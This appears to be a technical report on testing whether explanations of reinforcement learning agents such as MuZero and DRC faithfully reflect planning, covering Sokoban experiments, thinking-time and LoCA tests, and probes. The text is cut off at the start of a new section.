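# Testing whether explanations of reinforcement learning agents track the planning behind their decisions

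## What it means for an agent to plan and for an explanation to say so

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it reward. Researchers have trained agents to play Go, move simulated robots and time traffic lights. Many of these agents choose their actions with neural networks that people can't simply read, and the field of explainable reinforcement learning tries to explain what they do. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières (2026) reviews more than 250 papers in the field and finds no agreement even on how to classify the methods. Some methods describe an agent's behaviour as a whole, some a sequence of actions, and some a single choice.

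Explanations of an agent's individual choices often refer to the future. For example, a user might be told that the agent pushed one box first because it foresaw that the other order would leave the second box stuck. Whether that is true depends on what the agent computed before the move. It may have represented both orders, compared their outcomes and acted on the comparison. But an agent could also make the same push out of trained habit, without representing what would happen to the second box. The push looks the same from outside in both cases, so observing it doesn't show whether the explanation is true.

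### Sokoban and the basic terms

Sokoban, a Japanese puzzle game from 1981, has become a standard test of planning in this field, and it provides a concrete example for the basic terms. The player walks around a small walled grid and pushes boxes onto target squares, but can push only one box at a time and can never pull one. A box in a corner therefore stays there, and a careless push can make a level unsolvable long before this becomes apparent. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) uses a version with an eight-by-eight grid, four boxes and four targets.

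The state is the situation the agent faces, here the whole arrangement of walls, boxes, targets and player. An action is a move the agent can make: up, down, left, right, or staying put. After each action the agent receives a reward, which is a number. Bush and colleagues give −0.01 for every step, +1 for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing one off, and +10 once all four boxes are on targets. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state.

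Training aims at the sum of all rewards to come, with later ones usually counting for less. Researchers write this sum, the return from time *t*, as

G_t = R_t + γR_{t+1} + γ²R_{t+2} + …

where R_t is the reward at time *t* and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. Bush and colleagues set γ to 0.97, so that a bonus of 10 lying twenty steps ahead counts for about 5.4 now. The value of a state is the return the agent expects from that state if it carries on with its policy, and the value of an action is the return it expects after taking that action first.

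A value is a forecast of total future reward that doesn't specify which actions lead to it. An agent can therefore estimate value very accurately without having a plan, if a plan is a sequence of possible future actions that the agent represents before acting.

### Looking ahead before the move or during training

A chess player may make the same move from memory or after calculating the replies to it. Agents also differ in whether they plan before acting. An agent that uses decision-time planning forms plans and evaluates their predicted consequences to choose its present action. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes such an agent as evaluating possible outcomes and then picking the most promising action or sequence of actions. An agent with a reactive policy goes straight from the present input to an action.

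In an intermediate case that causes much confusion, an agent uses a world model, a component that predicts how the environment responds to actions, only while it is learning. The agent improves its policy using experience simulated by the model, then applies the finished policy directly when it acts. Researchers mostly call this background planning, though learning-time planning is a plainer name. *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) cites the Dyna algorithm as the classic example.

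Hamrick and colleagues also ran an experiment that shows how much the two kinds of planning can differ. They studied MuZero, which *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced. MuZero first turns its observations into a hidden state, a list of numbers. A learned dynamics function takes a hidden state and a candidate action and returns a predicted reward and the next hidden state. A prediction function gives a value and a set of promising actions for each hidden state. MuZero uses these functions to run a Monte Carlo tree search. Each simulation follows promising actions down a tree of imagined moves until it reaches an untried one, adds that move to the tree, and passes the estimated return back up to the root. After 800 simulations in board games, or 50 in Atari video games, MuZero picks its action according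 to how often the search visited each option. MuZero is an explicit planner because the search is part of the program and anyone can log it. The log is not easy to read, however, because training ties the hidden states to rewards, values and policies without requiring them to look like a board.

Hamrick and colleagues switched off MuZero's search at different points and tested the results on eight tasks, including Sokoban and a small version of Go. They scaled the scores so that an untrained network got 0% and the full MuZero got 100%. A version that used its model only to compute learning targets, and only one step deep, reached a median of 46.7%. A version that searched throughout training but took its test moves directly from the policy network reached 90.3%. Search at test time helped a lot in Go and in Acrobot, where the agent swings up a jointed pendulum, but added little in most of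 the other tasks. Schrittwieser and colleagues had similarly found that MuZero played Atari well even with a single simulation, and they suggested that the policy network had absorbed the benefits of search.

So the same network is a decision-time planner when the search is running and a reactive policy when it isn't. It would be false to explain a reactive move as the result of foresight at the time of the move, even though foresight during training produced the habit behind it. An accurate explanation would attribute the foresight to training.

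### Which agents count as planning

With MuZero the program settles the matter. It settles nothing for the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC, which Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, built to see whether planning could arise unasked. DRC is model-free: its designers neither give it a world model nor train a separate one for it. Its core is a stack of recurrent layers, each with a memory laid out as a grid, and it runs the whole stack several times on the same observation before it acts. If i_t is the encoded observation, s_{t,n} the memory after the *n*-th of these internal ticks, and f the stack with its trained weights, then

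s_{t,n} = f(i_t, s_{t,n−1}), for n = 1, …, N.

The agent that Bush and colleagues analysed has three layers and runs three ticks of computation per move. Each layer keeps 32 numbers for every square of the board. After 250 million training steps, the agent solved 97.3% of levels it had never seen. Nobody specified what it should compute during the ticks, and it may or may not use them to plan.

Guez and colleagues took what they call a behaviourist approach, identifying planning by its effects rather than by what happens inside the agent. An agent that plans should cope with new situations, learn from little data, and do better with more time to think. To motivate this approach, they asked whether a definition of planning ought to exclude a network that has learned from examples to copy a planner almost perfectly. The approach is reasonable for studying competence but less useful for judging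 explanations. Someone who writes "because it foresaw" is making a claim about the agent's process, and a network that copies a planner can produce nearly the same behaviour by a different process.

*Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Chung, Niekum and Krueger, 2024) defines an agent as planning when it interacts with an environment simulator or a world model to inform its choice of actions. MuZero meets this definition, as does Thinker, an agent that learns how to query its world model. DRC does not, because it uses neither a simulator nor a world model, whatever its activations (the numbers a network computes internally on the way to its output) may represent. The paper still classifies DRC as an "implicit planning agent" because it behaves as though it planned, so the label is broader than the definition. An advantage of the definition is that one can usually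 apply it by reading the code. Taken literally, however, it is also lax, because an agent that simulated a single step and fed the result into its network would qualify without having compared anything.

Bush and colleagues put the weight on the process. They set three conditions:

1. The agent forms plans, which they take to be sequences of potential future actions.
2. It evaluates those plans by predicting their consequences.
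3. The plans influence it when it acts.

The definition leaves open how the agent makes its predictions, which is its only intended departure from the usual model-based definition. MuZero meets the conditions, and so does DRC if its activations turn out to implement the prediction and planning. The conditions exclude planning during learning, as Bush and colleagues make explicit, and agents that form a plan but choose their actions on some other basis. A network with a good value estimate might count as predicting consequences, since the prediction may happen "somehow", but this isn't enough for planning because a value contains no sequence of actions and so is not a plan.

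The three conditions are the better standard for judging explanations. A user who reads that an agent foresaw a blocked path wants to know whether it did, and hardly cares whether the program has a part named "world model". Checking the conditions requires looking inside the network. Bush and colleagues did so and report that their DRC agent meets all three, and *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) locates the plan of a Sokoban-playing network in particular channels of its memory. An agent that has no search in its program but has learned to search in its activations is an implicit planner.

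The usual contrast is an agent called IMPALA. Lasse Espeholt and colleagues introduced the name in *IMPALA* (2018) for a training method, and Chung and colleagues also use it for an agent they trained with that method, a convolutional network (the standard kind for images and grids). They class this agent as non-planning because it has no world model or planning algorithm and does not behave like a planner. But they left the interpretation of the agents' inner states to later work, so the agent should be described only as "treated as non-planning". The name can also mislead because Bush and colleagues used the IMPALA method to train their DRC agent, which has a different network.

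### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation can misrepresent how an agent made its decision or fail to convince the reader, and these two failures are largely independent. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind a model's output, and plausible if people find it convincing. They wrote about language processing, but the distinction isn't specific to that field. Their clearest example is a system with a second component that learned to write explanations from ones written by people. Its explanations will sound right, but nothing makes them reflect how the first component decided.

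Usefulness also does not show that an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights words in a text to explain its decisions. It highlights random content words when the decision is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users trust the better-looking highlights and so perform better with the system, although every highlight is false as an account of the decision. For this reason, Jacovi and Goldberg want human judgement kept out of tests of faithfulness. People who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. User studies can still measure plausibility, but *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022), which makes this point, warns that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may deceive users about the model's rationale.

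Measuring faithfulness is harder. Jacovi and Goldberg found that much of the literature assumes two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Planning agents are a counterexample. MuZero and a policy network trained to copy its moves could agree on nearly every position, but an explanation in terms of foresight would be faithful only to MuZero. A test that compares only decisions cannot distinguish them where they agree. The problem extends beyond planning. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, because researchers must rely on proxies for a process they cannot observe directly, and different proxies may capture different aspects of it.

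Two of Jacovi and Goldberg's recommendations apply here. The first is not to trust a system merely because its designers call it interpretable by construction. A printed search tree, for example, records what the program computed, but it takes a separate check to show whether that computation determined the action. The second is to judge faithfulness by degree rather than as a yes or no, since any explanation simplifies and a determined critic will always find a case where it is wrong.

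### Four claims in one sentence

One way to judge an explanation by degrees is to split it into separate claims. Bush and colleagues designed Sokoban levels in which a box stands next to a target at the mouth of a corridor, with a second box and target at the far end. Pushing the near box straight onto its target earns a reward at once but seals the corridor. Suppose an agent pushes that box aside instead, and someone explains that it did so because it foresaw that the direct push would cut it off from the far box. This explanation contains four separate claims, and different evidence would refute each. This division and its names are new to this report.

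| Claim | In the corridor level | Evidence that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast: what the agent will do, or what will happen | The direct push would seal the corridor, and the agent will now go in for the far box | Someone plays out the direct push and the far box stays within reach, or the agent never enters the corridor |
| Representation: the agent represented that future before acting | Before the push, the agent represented the blocked corridor | The log of its search contains no such future, or probes find no trace of it in the activations |
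| Evaluation: the agent compared that future with alternatives | It weighed the direct push against the detour | It only ever formed one option, or it keeps to a plan after a change to the level has made that plan a bad one |
| Dependence: with a different forecast, it would have acted otherwise | Had it forecast an open corridor, it would have made the direct push | Someone alters the forecast inside the agent, and the agent makes the same move |

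A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a given fact from a network's activations. A probe's failure is weaker evidence than a gap in a search log, because the network may hold the same information in a form the probe cannot detect. For example, Bush and colleagues found that probes for the action their agent would take a given number of steps later did poorly, while probes for what would happen on each square did well. A probe's success can also mislead, because if a probe can predict the same fact from the board alone, it may be doing the forecasting itself.

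The last three claims correspond closely to the three conditions of Bush and colleagues. The forecast claim has no counterpart there because it concerns the world and the agent's later behavior. An observer can check it without examining the agent's internals, which makes it the easiest claim to test but the least informative about planning. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) makes this point about language models with the example of a model that only ever outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its future outputs, even though the task requires no planning. Hanna and Ameisen add that probes often decode information that a network never uses, so a representation claim can be true when the dependence claim is false. Their definition of planning therefore requires the internal representation of a future word to cause the model both to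 produce that word and to write a lead-up that the word fits. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) likewise requires that the model encode the future word and that this encoding influence what comes before the word.

There are other cases in which some of these claims are true and others false. MuZero repeats its search at every step, and Chung and colleagues note that it may then drop the line it favoured a moment earlier. A forecast that it would follow that line would be wrong, even though it may have represented the line, compared it with others and moved because of it. An explanation can thus be faithful about the agent's planning but wrong about its future actions, if the agent made the same mistake. An agent might also form a single route and follow it without considering others. Its action would depend on the plan, but it would be false to say that it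 chose the route because it was better than the alternatives.

*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) breaks the result on DRC into statements that can be checked separately, and evidence for one does not settle whether the others are true. For instance, one statement is that the agent's representations reach several steps ahead, and another is that the agent revises a plan when the current route is infeasible or worse than another.

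### Explanations that present consequences

Many researchers want explanations to refer to the future, with good reason. The position paper *Explainability in reinforcement learning* (Krajna, Brcic and colleagues, 2022) contrasts two answers to the question of why a self-driving car stopped. The answer it calls reactive is that a pedestrian appeared in front of the car. The one it calls proactive is that the car stopped because it would otherwise have run the pedestrian over and caused possibly fatal injuries, which it did not want.

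Krajna and colleagues hold that explanations should be proactive. They argue that people care about consequences, and that a reactive explanation works only when the listener can infer them. Everyone knows what happens to a pedestrian hit by a car, but few people can predict the consequences of a system's decisions in an unfamiliar domain. There, a saliency map, which highlights the parts of the input that most affect the output, leaves them to guess what the decision will lead to. In chess or Go, the purpose of a move may become clear only much later, so an explanation limited to the current position omits the reason for the move.

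This argument is persuasive about what listeners need, but it does not establish that the agent considered any of those consequences. The term "reactive" can cause confusion here because Krajna and colleagues use it to describe an explanation, while elsewhere it describes an agent's policy. A car whose training penalised collisions might brake by reflex whenever a pedestrian-like shape fills the camera image. The proactive explanation would be right about the injuries but would wrongly imply that the car had compared possible outcomes.

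Krajna and colleagues recognise the gap. They require an explanation to account for the decision-maker's own computation, including its limited information and resources, and they warn that a dishonest party could hide the real grounds for a decision by citing other, benevolent consequences that support the same choice. For simplicity, however, they propose to begin with what they call the ontological perspective, which assumes an exact solution and leaves aside how it is found. Their example of a good explanation for a shortest-path problem consists of the path itself, a list of the next-best paths and a proof that none is shorter. This explanation could be correct even for an agent that had memorised the route.

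Krajna and colleagues say that a proactive explanation needs a predictive model, which supplies the consequences the explanation cites. That model need not be part of the agent. To predict what their DRC and IMPALA agents would do next, Chung and colleagues trained a world model alongside them and ran each agent inside it. Neither agent used this model to choose its actions. Someone could turn the simulated play into an explanation of why the IMPALA agent went left, naming the box it would reach four moves later, and the prediction might be right every time. But because the agent never had access to the simulation, a correct prediction from it gives no support to the claims that the agent represented that future, compared it with another or acted because of it.

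## Testing from behaviour whether an agent looks ahead

Someone who can run an agent but can't inspect its network can still learn something about how it chooses actions. One kind of experiment gives the agent more time to compute before it moves. Another changes the value of a distant goal and checks whether the agent changes course. The results provide evidence about whether the agent looks ahead in general, but they can't show what it foresaw before a particular move.

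### Extra time to think

An agent that works out possible futures before acting should do better with more time to work them out. Guez and colleagues tested this on their DRC agents. At the start of each Sokoban level they replaced the agent's chosen action with one that does nothing, for up to ten steps. The board stayed the same while the network went on computing and kept its memory from step to step. With three ticks per step, six such steps mean that the agent makes its first real move after 21 ticks instead of three. The quantity of interest is the gain

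Δ(k) = S(k) − S(0),

where S(k) is the share of levels the agent solves after k forced steps.

Guez and colleagues ran five trained networks on the same 5,000 medium-difficulty levels, and the extra steps raised the solve rate by about 5%. An LSTM, a recurrent network without DRC's grid-shaped memory, did not improve, so extra steps don't help every network that has a memory. The choice of levels may have favoured DRC, however. The medium set contains only levels that a small DRC network failed ten times with its memory wiped at every step. Computation carried over from earlier steps is especially likely to help on these levels.

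In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own DRC agent. They found a rise of 4.7% on medium levels with six extra steps, and a slight drop beyond sixteen. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, a later paper on the same network, reports the same rise but a different number of steps, with the first observation fed to the network ten times.

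The gain from extra ticks may not come from comparing possible futures. During training, DRC had to move after three ticks, so its activations may still be changing when it makes its first moves in a level. Extra ticks might let them settle, either into a route or into a better representation of the board, such as a map of the squares from which a box can no longer reach a target. A reactive rule applied to that map would produce better moves without representing any sequence of actions. Bush and colleagues similarly ask whether DRC's planning-like behaviour might come from complex learned heuristics. The levelling-off of the gain doesn't show which explanation is right, because both a settling process and a search that had run out of useful options would level off.

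Taufeeque and colleagues found that levels the agent solved only after more thinking steps tended to have longer optimal solutions. On the levels that six extra steps made solvable, the agent without those steps put its first box on a target about four steps too early. In one of these levels, it began with the wrong box and cut another off from its target. With six extra steps, it pushed the boxes in an order that left room for all of them. A static map of bad squares would not easily account for this change in order, though a richer heuristic might.

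They also compared the number of thinking steps a level needed with the work A\* needed to solve it, and found no correlation. A\* is a standard search algorithm that finds a shortest solution by exploring possible positions one after another. If DRC searched in the same way, levels that take A\* more work should have needed more thinking. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude, with low confidence, that the network does not generate several plans and pick the best, though they allow that it might search using a different heuristic. They attribute the gain to the extra steps preventing greedy moves before the plan has stabilised. If so, settling is compatible with planning, because the network is settling on a plan. Probes, covered in a later section, show the decoded plan improving over these steps. On their account, the agent represents a future before acting, but the thinking-time test doesn't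 show whether it compares that future with others.

The agent also takes extra time without being forced to. Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that it sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, mostly within the first five steps of a level, although every step reduces its reward. Six forced thinking steps removed about 75% of these early circles. In another experiment, they froze the board when the agent was about to walk a circle, for as many steps as the circle would have taken. In at least 60% of levels, the agent then followed the same path as before for at least 30 steps, so the extra time seems to matter more than the walking. These results are good evidence that training rewarded the agent for delaying, but the agent could be using the delay for any computation that takes several steps.

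A zero gain is also hard to interpret. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a ResNet, a network that processes each observation in a single pass and has no memory. It solved 97.9% of ordinary test levels, against 99.3% for DRC. Repeating the observation makes a ResNet repeat the same computation, so the test can't detect looking ahead within a single pass. Extra search can also add little even to an agent that certainly searches, as MuZero's good Atari play with a single simulation shows.

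### Changing what a goal is worth

Psychologists faced a similar problem with animals. A rat that has learned to press a lever for food may press out of habit or because it expects the food. In a revaluation test, the experimenter changes how much the rat values the food while it is away from the lever, for example by letting it eat its fill, and then observes whether it still presses. A full rat that expects the food and takes its new value into account should press less as soon as it returns to the lever, while one acting out of habit should keep pressing until it has found the result unrewarding.

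In 2011 the neuroscientist Nathaniel Daw and colleagues published a related test for people, the two-step task. On each trial a participant chooses between two options. Option A usually leads to one pair of further options and option B to another, but about 30% of the time each leads to the other's pair. The participant then picks from the pair and either wins money or doesn't, with chances that drift slowly over the session. The informative trials are those in which someone chooses A, lands by a rare transition in B's usual pair, and wins. A habit that strengthens whatever came before a win makes A more likely next time. Someone who uses a model of the task should switch to B, because B more reliably leads back to the pair that just paid. Daw's participants showed a mixture of both patterns.

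Neuroscientists call the first pattern model-free and the second model-based. *The LoCA Regret* (van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues, 2020) explains that a model-free system evaluates actions by looking back at the rewards they led to, while a model-based system does so by looking ahead to the available possibilities. The paper adds that similar behaviour can come from very different internal processes. In the two-step task, for example, an agent with a memory, trained on thousands of trials, could learn a fixed rule to switch after a win that followed a rare transition, and so produce the model-based pattern without looking ahead.

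### The LoCA test

Van Seijen and colleagues turned the idea into a test for reinforcement learning agents, which they named Local Change Adaptation, or LoCA. The environment has two goals at opposite ends, T1 and T2. Around T1 lies a small zone that the agent can enter but not leave. The original test has three phases:

1. The agent trains across the whole environment, with T1 worth 4 and T2 worth 2, until its learning has converged.
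2. The reward at T1 falls to 1. T2 is still worth 2. Every training episode now starts inside the zone around T1, so the agent experiences the new reward but sees nothing of the rest of the environment.
3. The agent trains across the whole environment again, with the new rewards. At intervals the experimenters stop training, start the agent about halfway between the goals, and record how often it reaches T2 in time.

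Changing the reward at one spot reverses the best policy almost everywhere. If T1 is d₁ steps away and T2 is d₂ steps away, the agent in phase 1 should prefer T1 whenever 4γ^d₁ > 2γ^d₂. With the discount factor of 0.97 that van Seijen and colleagues used in a grid 25 squares long, the agent should prefer T1 unless it is at least 23 steps further away than T2. After the change, T2 has the same advantage over T1. An agent that accounts for the change should therefore head for T2 from nearly every square outside the zone, including squares it has not visited since the reward fell.

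Van Seijen and colleagues score the agent by its LoCA regret,

regret = Σᵢ (1 − fᵢ) · Δ_train,

where fᵢ is the fraction of runs that reach T2 at the i-th check and Δ_train is the number of training steps between checks. A regret of zero means that the agent went to T2 from the start of phase 3, before any retraining outside the zone. In the grid, an agent that learned a table of transitions and rewards and recomputed all its values from that table scored zero. It still scored zero when its learning rate was ten times lower, so the test does not confuse slow learning with a failure to use a model. Sarsa(λ), a standard model-free method, had a regret of about 14,900 steps.

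They then tested MuZero on a version of Mountain Car, in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. MuZero's best regret was about 2,200 steps, against 7,300 for Sarsa(λ), a model-free method. MuZero adapted faster, but its regret was still well above zero even though it ran 50 simulations before every move. Doubling the simulations made no substantial difference. PlaNet, an agent that uses a learned model to search for good action sequences, could not solve this task, so they could not use the test to assess it.

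Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi, van Seijen and colleagues (2022) revised the test in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*. They argued that the speed of retraining in phase 3 is a poor measure of model-based learning. Once an agent can visit the whole environment again, almost any reinforcement learning method will eventually adapt, and better exploration or representations can speed this up. They therefore moved the decisive measurement to phase 2. While the agent trains only near T1, the experimenters periodically freeze its learning, start it from points all over the environment and compare its return with the best possible. An agent passes if its return is close to the best possible in phases 1 and 2. If it never mastered phase 1, the test is inconclusive.

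Wan and colleagues applied this version to PlaNet and DreamerV2 in a setup where a two-jointed arm, seen through camera images, has to reach one of two targets. DreamerV2 trains its policy on experience that its world model generates. Both agents learned the first task but failed to adapt to the second.

### Why agents with world models failed

Wan and colleagues found part of the explanation in three very simple agents. Each learned a tabular world model, and all three performed about equally well in phase 1, but only one adapted in phase 2.

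| Agent | What its model predicts | Which state's value it updates at each step | Adapted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| mb-1-r | The next state and reward | One picked at random from all states | Yes |
| mb-1-c | The next state and reward | The state it is in | No |
| mb-2-r | The state and rewards over two steps, given its usual behaviour | One picked at random from all states | No |

During phase 2, mb-1-c is always near T1, so it never revises the values of states elsewhere in the grid, even though its model contains the new reward. Wan and colleagues think a similar problem partly explains MuZero's result, because MuZero learns its values from states along the paths it has taken.

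The problem with mb-2-r is its model, which predicts two steps ahead from only the first action. Its predictions therefore depend on what the agent usually did for the second action during training. By the end of phase 1, the agent usually headed for T1, and outside the zone the predictions still reflect that behaviour even after T1 has lost most of its reward.

Average return in phase 2 can be a misleading measure of adaptation. Sarsa(λ), a model-free method, scored higher than both failing agents even though it had not adapted. It kept going to T1 and collected a reward of 1 each time, while the failing agents mostly wandered back and forth and collected nothing.

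Two further failures affect agents whose world models are neural networks. PlaNet and DreamerV2 train their models on a replay buffer, a store of past experience. If the buffer is large, it still holds many visits to T1 from when the reward was 4, and the model keeps overestimating that reward. If the experimenters clear the buffer, the model learns the new reward at T1 but forgets the rewards elsewhere, because all the new experience comes from the zone. Wan and colleagues tried both arrangements and saw both errors in DreamerV2's predicted rewards.

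Later work repaired these failures. Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023), in *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*, made the buffer discard old experience only from the neighbourhood of new experience. This removes visits to T1 at the old reward but keeps visits to T2. PlaNet and DreamerV2 could then adapt. Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup (2024), in *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, instead gave the agent separate models for different parts of the environment, so it could update one without disturbing the others. The unmodified PlaNet and Dreamer agents failed again, but the modified ones adapted. Alver and colleagues also made the test harder by adding noisy rewards and, in one version, a zone around T1 that becomes slippery in phase 2.

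The failures of MuZero, PlaNet and DreamerV2 are thus specific to those agents and the way they store and use experience. They do not show how a newer world-model agent would perform, which would have to be tested separately.

### Learning from a change and planning a move

LoCA measures whether new knowledge spreads through an agent while it learns. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues argue that an agent can't pass without an internal world model, since it must change its behaviour in places where it has no new experience. But the test does not show when the agent uses the model. Alver and colleagues class PlaNet as a decision-time planner and Dreamer as a background planner, which plans while it learns. Both passed once their models stayed accurate. The modified Dreamer agent heads for T2 because training on imagined experience has already changed its policy. When the experimenters stop its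 learning and observe its behaviour, it applies that policy directly.

The same holds for DreamerV3, the successor to DreamerV2. *When in Doubt, Think Slow* (2024) says that DreamerV3 learns its policy entirely in trajectories that its world model generates. If it passed LoCA, that would be evidence of foresight during training only.

Failing the test does not prove that an agent acts without planning, either. MuZero searched before every move on Mountain Car and still had a regret above zero, because it compared possible futures using outdated values. If an explanation attributed its move to T1 to a high predicted reward there, it could describe MuZero's computation accurately even though the prediction was wrong.

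The test is even less informative for an agent like DRC. Researchers study DRC after training, when its weights are fixed and only its memory changes between moves. Its input includes the board but not the rewards, so the fixed agent cannot learn that a target has lost its value. It would keep pushing boxes to that target however well it planned the route. To test whether such an agent takes account of a change, researchers have to change something it can see, such as a wall. A later section uses edits of this kind to score explanations.

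### The lookup table

A more general objection applies to every test in this section. Suppose researchers record every history hᵢ (everything the agent had observed and done up to that point) and the action aᵢ that followed. Because the record is finite, someone could write a table T with T(hᵢ) = aᵢ for every entry and an arbitrary action for any other history. The table would reproduce the record exactly without representing or comparing any futures. The philosopher Ned Block made a well-known argument of this kind about intelligence in 1981.

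The objection applies to thinking-time results, because the table can have a separate entry, with its own action, for a history in which the first board appears seven times. It also applies to LoCA. As van Seijen and colleagues point out, a learning algorithm is itself a policy that takes the whole history of states, actions and rewards as its input, so the table could list what to do after a thousand visits to T1 at the lower reward.

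Success in situations that nobody could have listed weakens the objection in practice. There are about 24 trillion ways to place four boxes, four targets and a player on an open eight-by-eight Sokoban board, before counting different wall layouts. The DRC network of Taufeeque and colleagues has 1.29 million parameters and solves nearly all ordinary levels it has never seen, so it can't be using a stored list of boards.

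Guez and colleagues varied the training to see how far such generalisation goes. When trained on only 10,000 levels, a three-layer DRC did 6.5% worse on new levels than on its training levels, while a smaller one-layer version did 33.5% worse. They also tested agents trained with four boxes on levels with seven, where memorised solutions for four boxes would be of little use. Performance fell by 3.5% for the larger network and 18.5% for the smaller one.

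Success on new boards is strong evidence that an agent has not just memorised a list of boards, but much weaker evidence against a reactive policy. A compact rule, such as one that keeps boxes out of corners and pushes them along open lines towards targets, also works on new boards. The ResNet's 97.9% shows how well a network can do in a single pass, whatever it computes in that pass. New levels are better tests of planning when simple rules fail on them. An agent's mistakes can also be informative. Taufeeque and colleagues found a level in which DRC keeps trying indefinitely to put two boxes on the same target, which a thorough search would have rejected, so DRC is not doing a thorough search.

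A mathematical result makes the link between generalisation and world models more precise. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that can be given many different goals, each a sequence of up to n subgoals or a choice between such sequences. For every goal, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. They prove that the agent's choices then determine an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P in its environment, with

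|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For an agent with δ = 0.1 that can handle sequences of 101 subgoals, the estimate of a transition probability of 0.5 is accurate to within about 0.075.

The proof uses only the agent's choices, so researchers don't need to look inside the network. They give the agent a goal that it can meet in either of two incompatible ways, and its first action shows which way it treats as more likely to succeed. For instance, one way might require a certain move to work at most k times in n attempts, and the other might require it to work more than k times. The value of k at which the agent switches from one way to the other indicates how often the move works.

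The theorem does not cover every agent. Richens and colleagues also prove that we can learn nothing useful about the transition probabilities from the choices of an agent that is competent only at goals it must reach in the next step. DRC can't be given goals other than its one fixed objective, so the procedure can't be run on it as it stands. The original proof also assumes that the agent sees the full state of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) removes this assumption.

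Even where the theorem applies, it concerns what information a policy contains, not how the agent uses it. The theorem holds for any architecture, so an enormous table that listed a good action for every history and goal would meet its conditions. Researchers could extract an accurate world model from the table's entries, even though the table predicts nothing before it returns an action.

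## Explaining agents that run an explicit search

We know that an explicit planner such as MuZero looks ahead, without having to infer it from behaviour. An explanation can quote the saved search tree, which shows the futures the agent considered and the values it gave them. But even an accurate copy of the tree can mislead a user about why the agent chose its action.

### How MuZero builds its tree

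The root of MuZero's tree is the hidden state it computes from the current observation. Each branch is an action, and each further node is a predicted hidden state. For every action *a* from a state *s*, MuZero stores a visit count N, an average value Q and a prior P, the probability that its policy network gives the action before any search. Schrittwieser and colleagues divide each simulation into three stages:

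1. Selection starts at the root and repeatedly takes the action with the highest score, Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a)). Here N(s) is the total number of visits to all actions from *s*, and c is about 1.25 in small searches. The first term favours actions that have done well so far. The second favours actions that the policy network likes and the search has rarely tried.
2. Expansion begins when the simulation reaches an untried action. The learned model adds a node for the resulting hidden state, with a predicted reward, a value and a prior for each action that could follow.
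3. Backup adds the predicted rewards along the path to the new node's value, with discounting, to get an estimated return G. Each action on the path then gets a new average, (N·Q + G) / (N + 1), and one more visit.

After the last simulation, MuZero chooses a root action with probability proportional to N^(1/T), where N is the action's visit count and T is the temperature. At a low temperature, it almost always chooses the most-visited action.

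### A worked example

Suppose that MuZero faces the corridor level described earlier, in which pushing the near box straight onto its target seals off the far box. The numbers below are invented, except that the visit counts follow from the selection formula. To keep the arithmetic short, values run from 0 to 1, there are only three actions, and every simulation that starts with the same action returns the same value. Fifty simulations then give this tree:

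| First action | Prior | Average value | Visits | Most-visited continuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push the near box onto its target | 0.60 | 0.30 | 11 | Turn towards the far box |
| Push the near box aside | 0.30 | 0.70 | 37 | Enter the corridor and push the far box |
| Walk away | 0.10 | 0.40 | 2 | Return to the near box |

In a 51st simulation, pushing the box aside would score 0.70 + 1.25 × 0.30 × √50 / 38, or about 0.77. The direct push would score 0.74 and walking away 0.70, so the simulation would start by pushing the box aside. If it ended in a poor position worth 0.32, the average for that action would fall from 0.70 to 0.69.

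At a low temperature, MuZero pushes the box aside, whereas its policy network alone ranks the direct push highest. At a temperature of 1, which Schrittwieser and colleagues use for the first half of training on Atari, MuZero would make the direct push 22% of the time. Someone explaining such a move should say that it was drawn at random, because the search ranked another move higher.

The tree bears differently on each of the four claims in an explanation. The most-visited line gives the forecast claim that MuZero will push the box aside, enter the corridor and push the far box, which an observer can check by watching. The line through the direct push is evidence for the representation claim, since MuZero did compute a future beyond that push. However, the saved tree contains only actions, numbers and hidden states, so showing that one of those hidden states represents a blocked corridor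 takes further work.

The rejected branches support the evaluation claim. MuZero visited the direct push 11 times and gave it a much lower value than the push aside, so it did compare the two. It visited walking away only twice, so it would be an exaggeration to say that it weighed all three options carefully.

The search tree alone isn't enough to support the dependence claim. MuZero's program chooses the move from the visit counts, which ties the move to the search more strongly than in a network without such a rule (a later section describes a chess network that overrides its own look-ahead). But 50 simulations together produced those counts, and the record doesn't show which simulations could have come out differently without changing the move.

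### What experts found by reading trees

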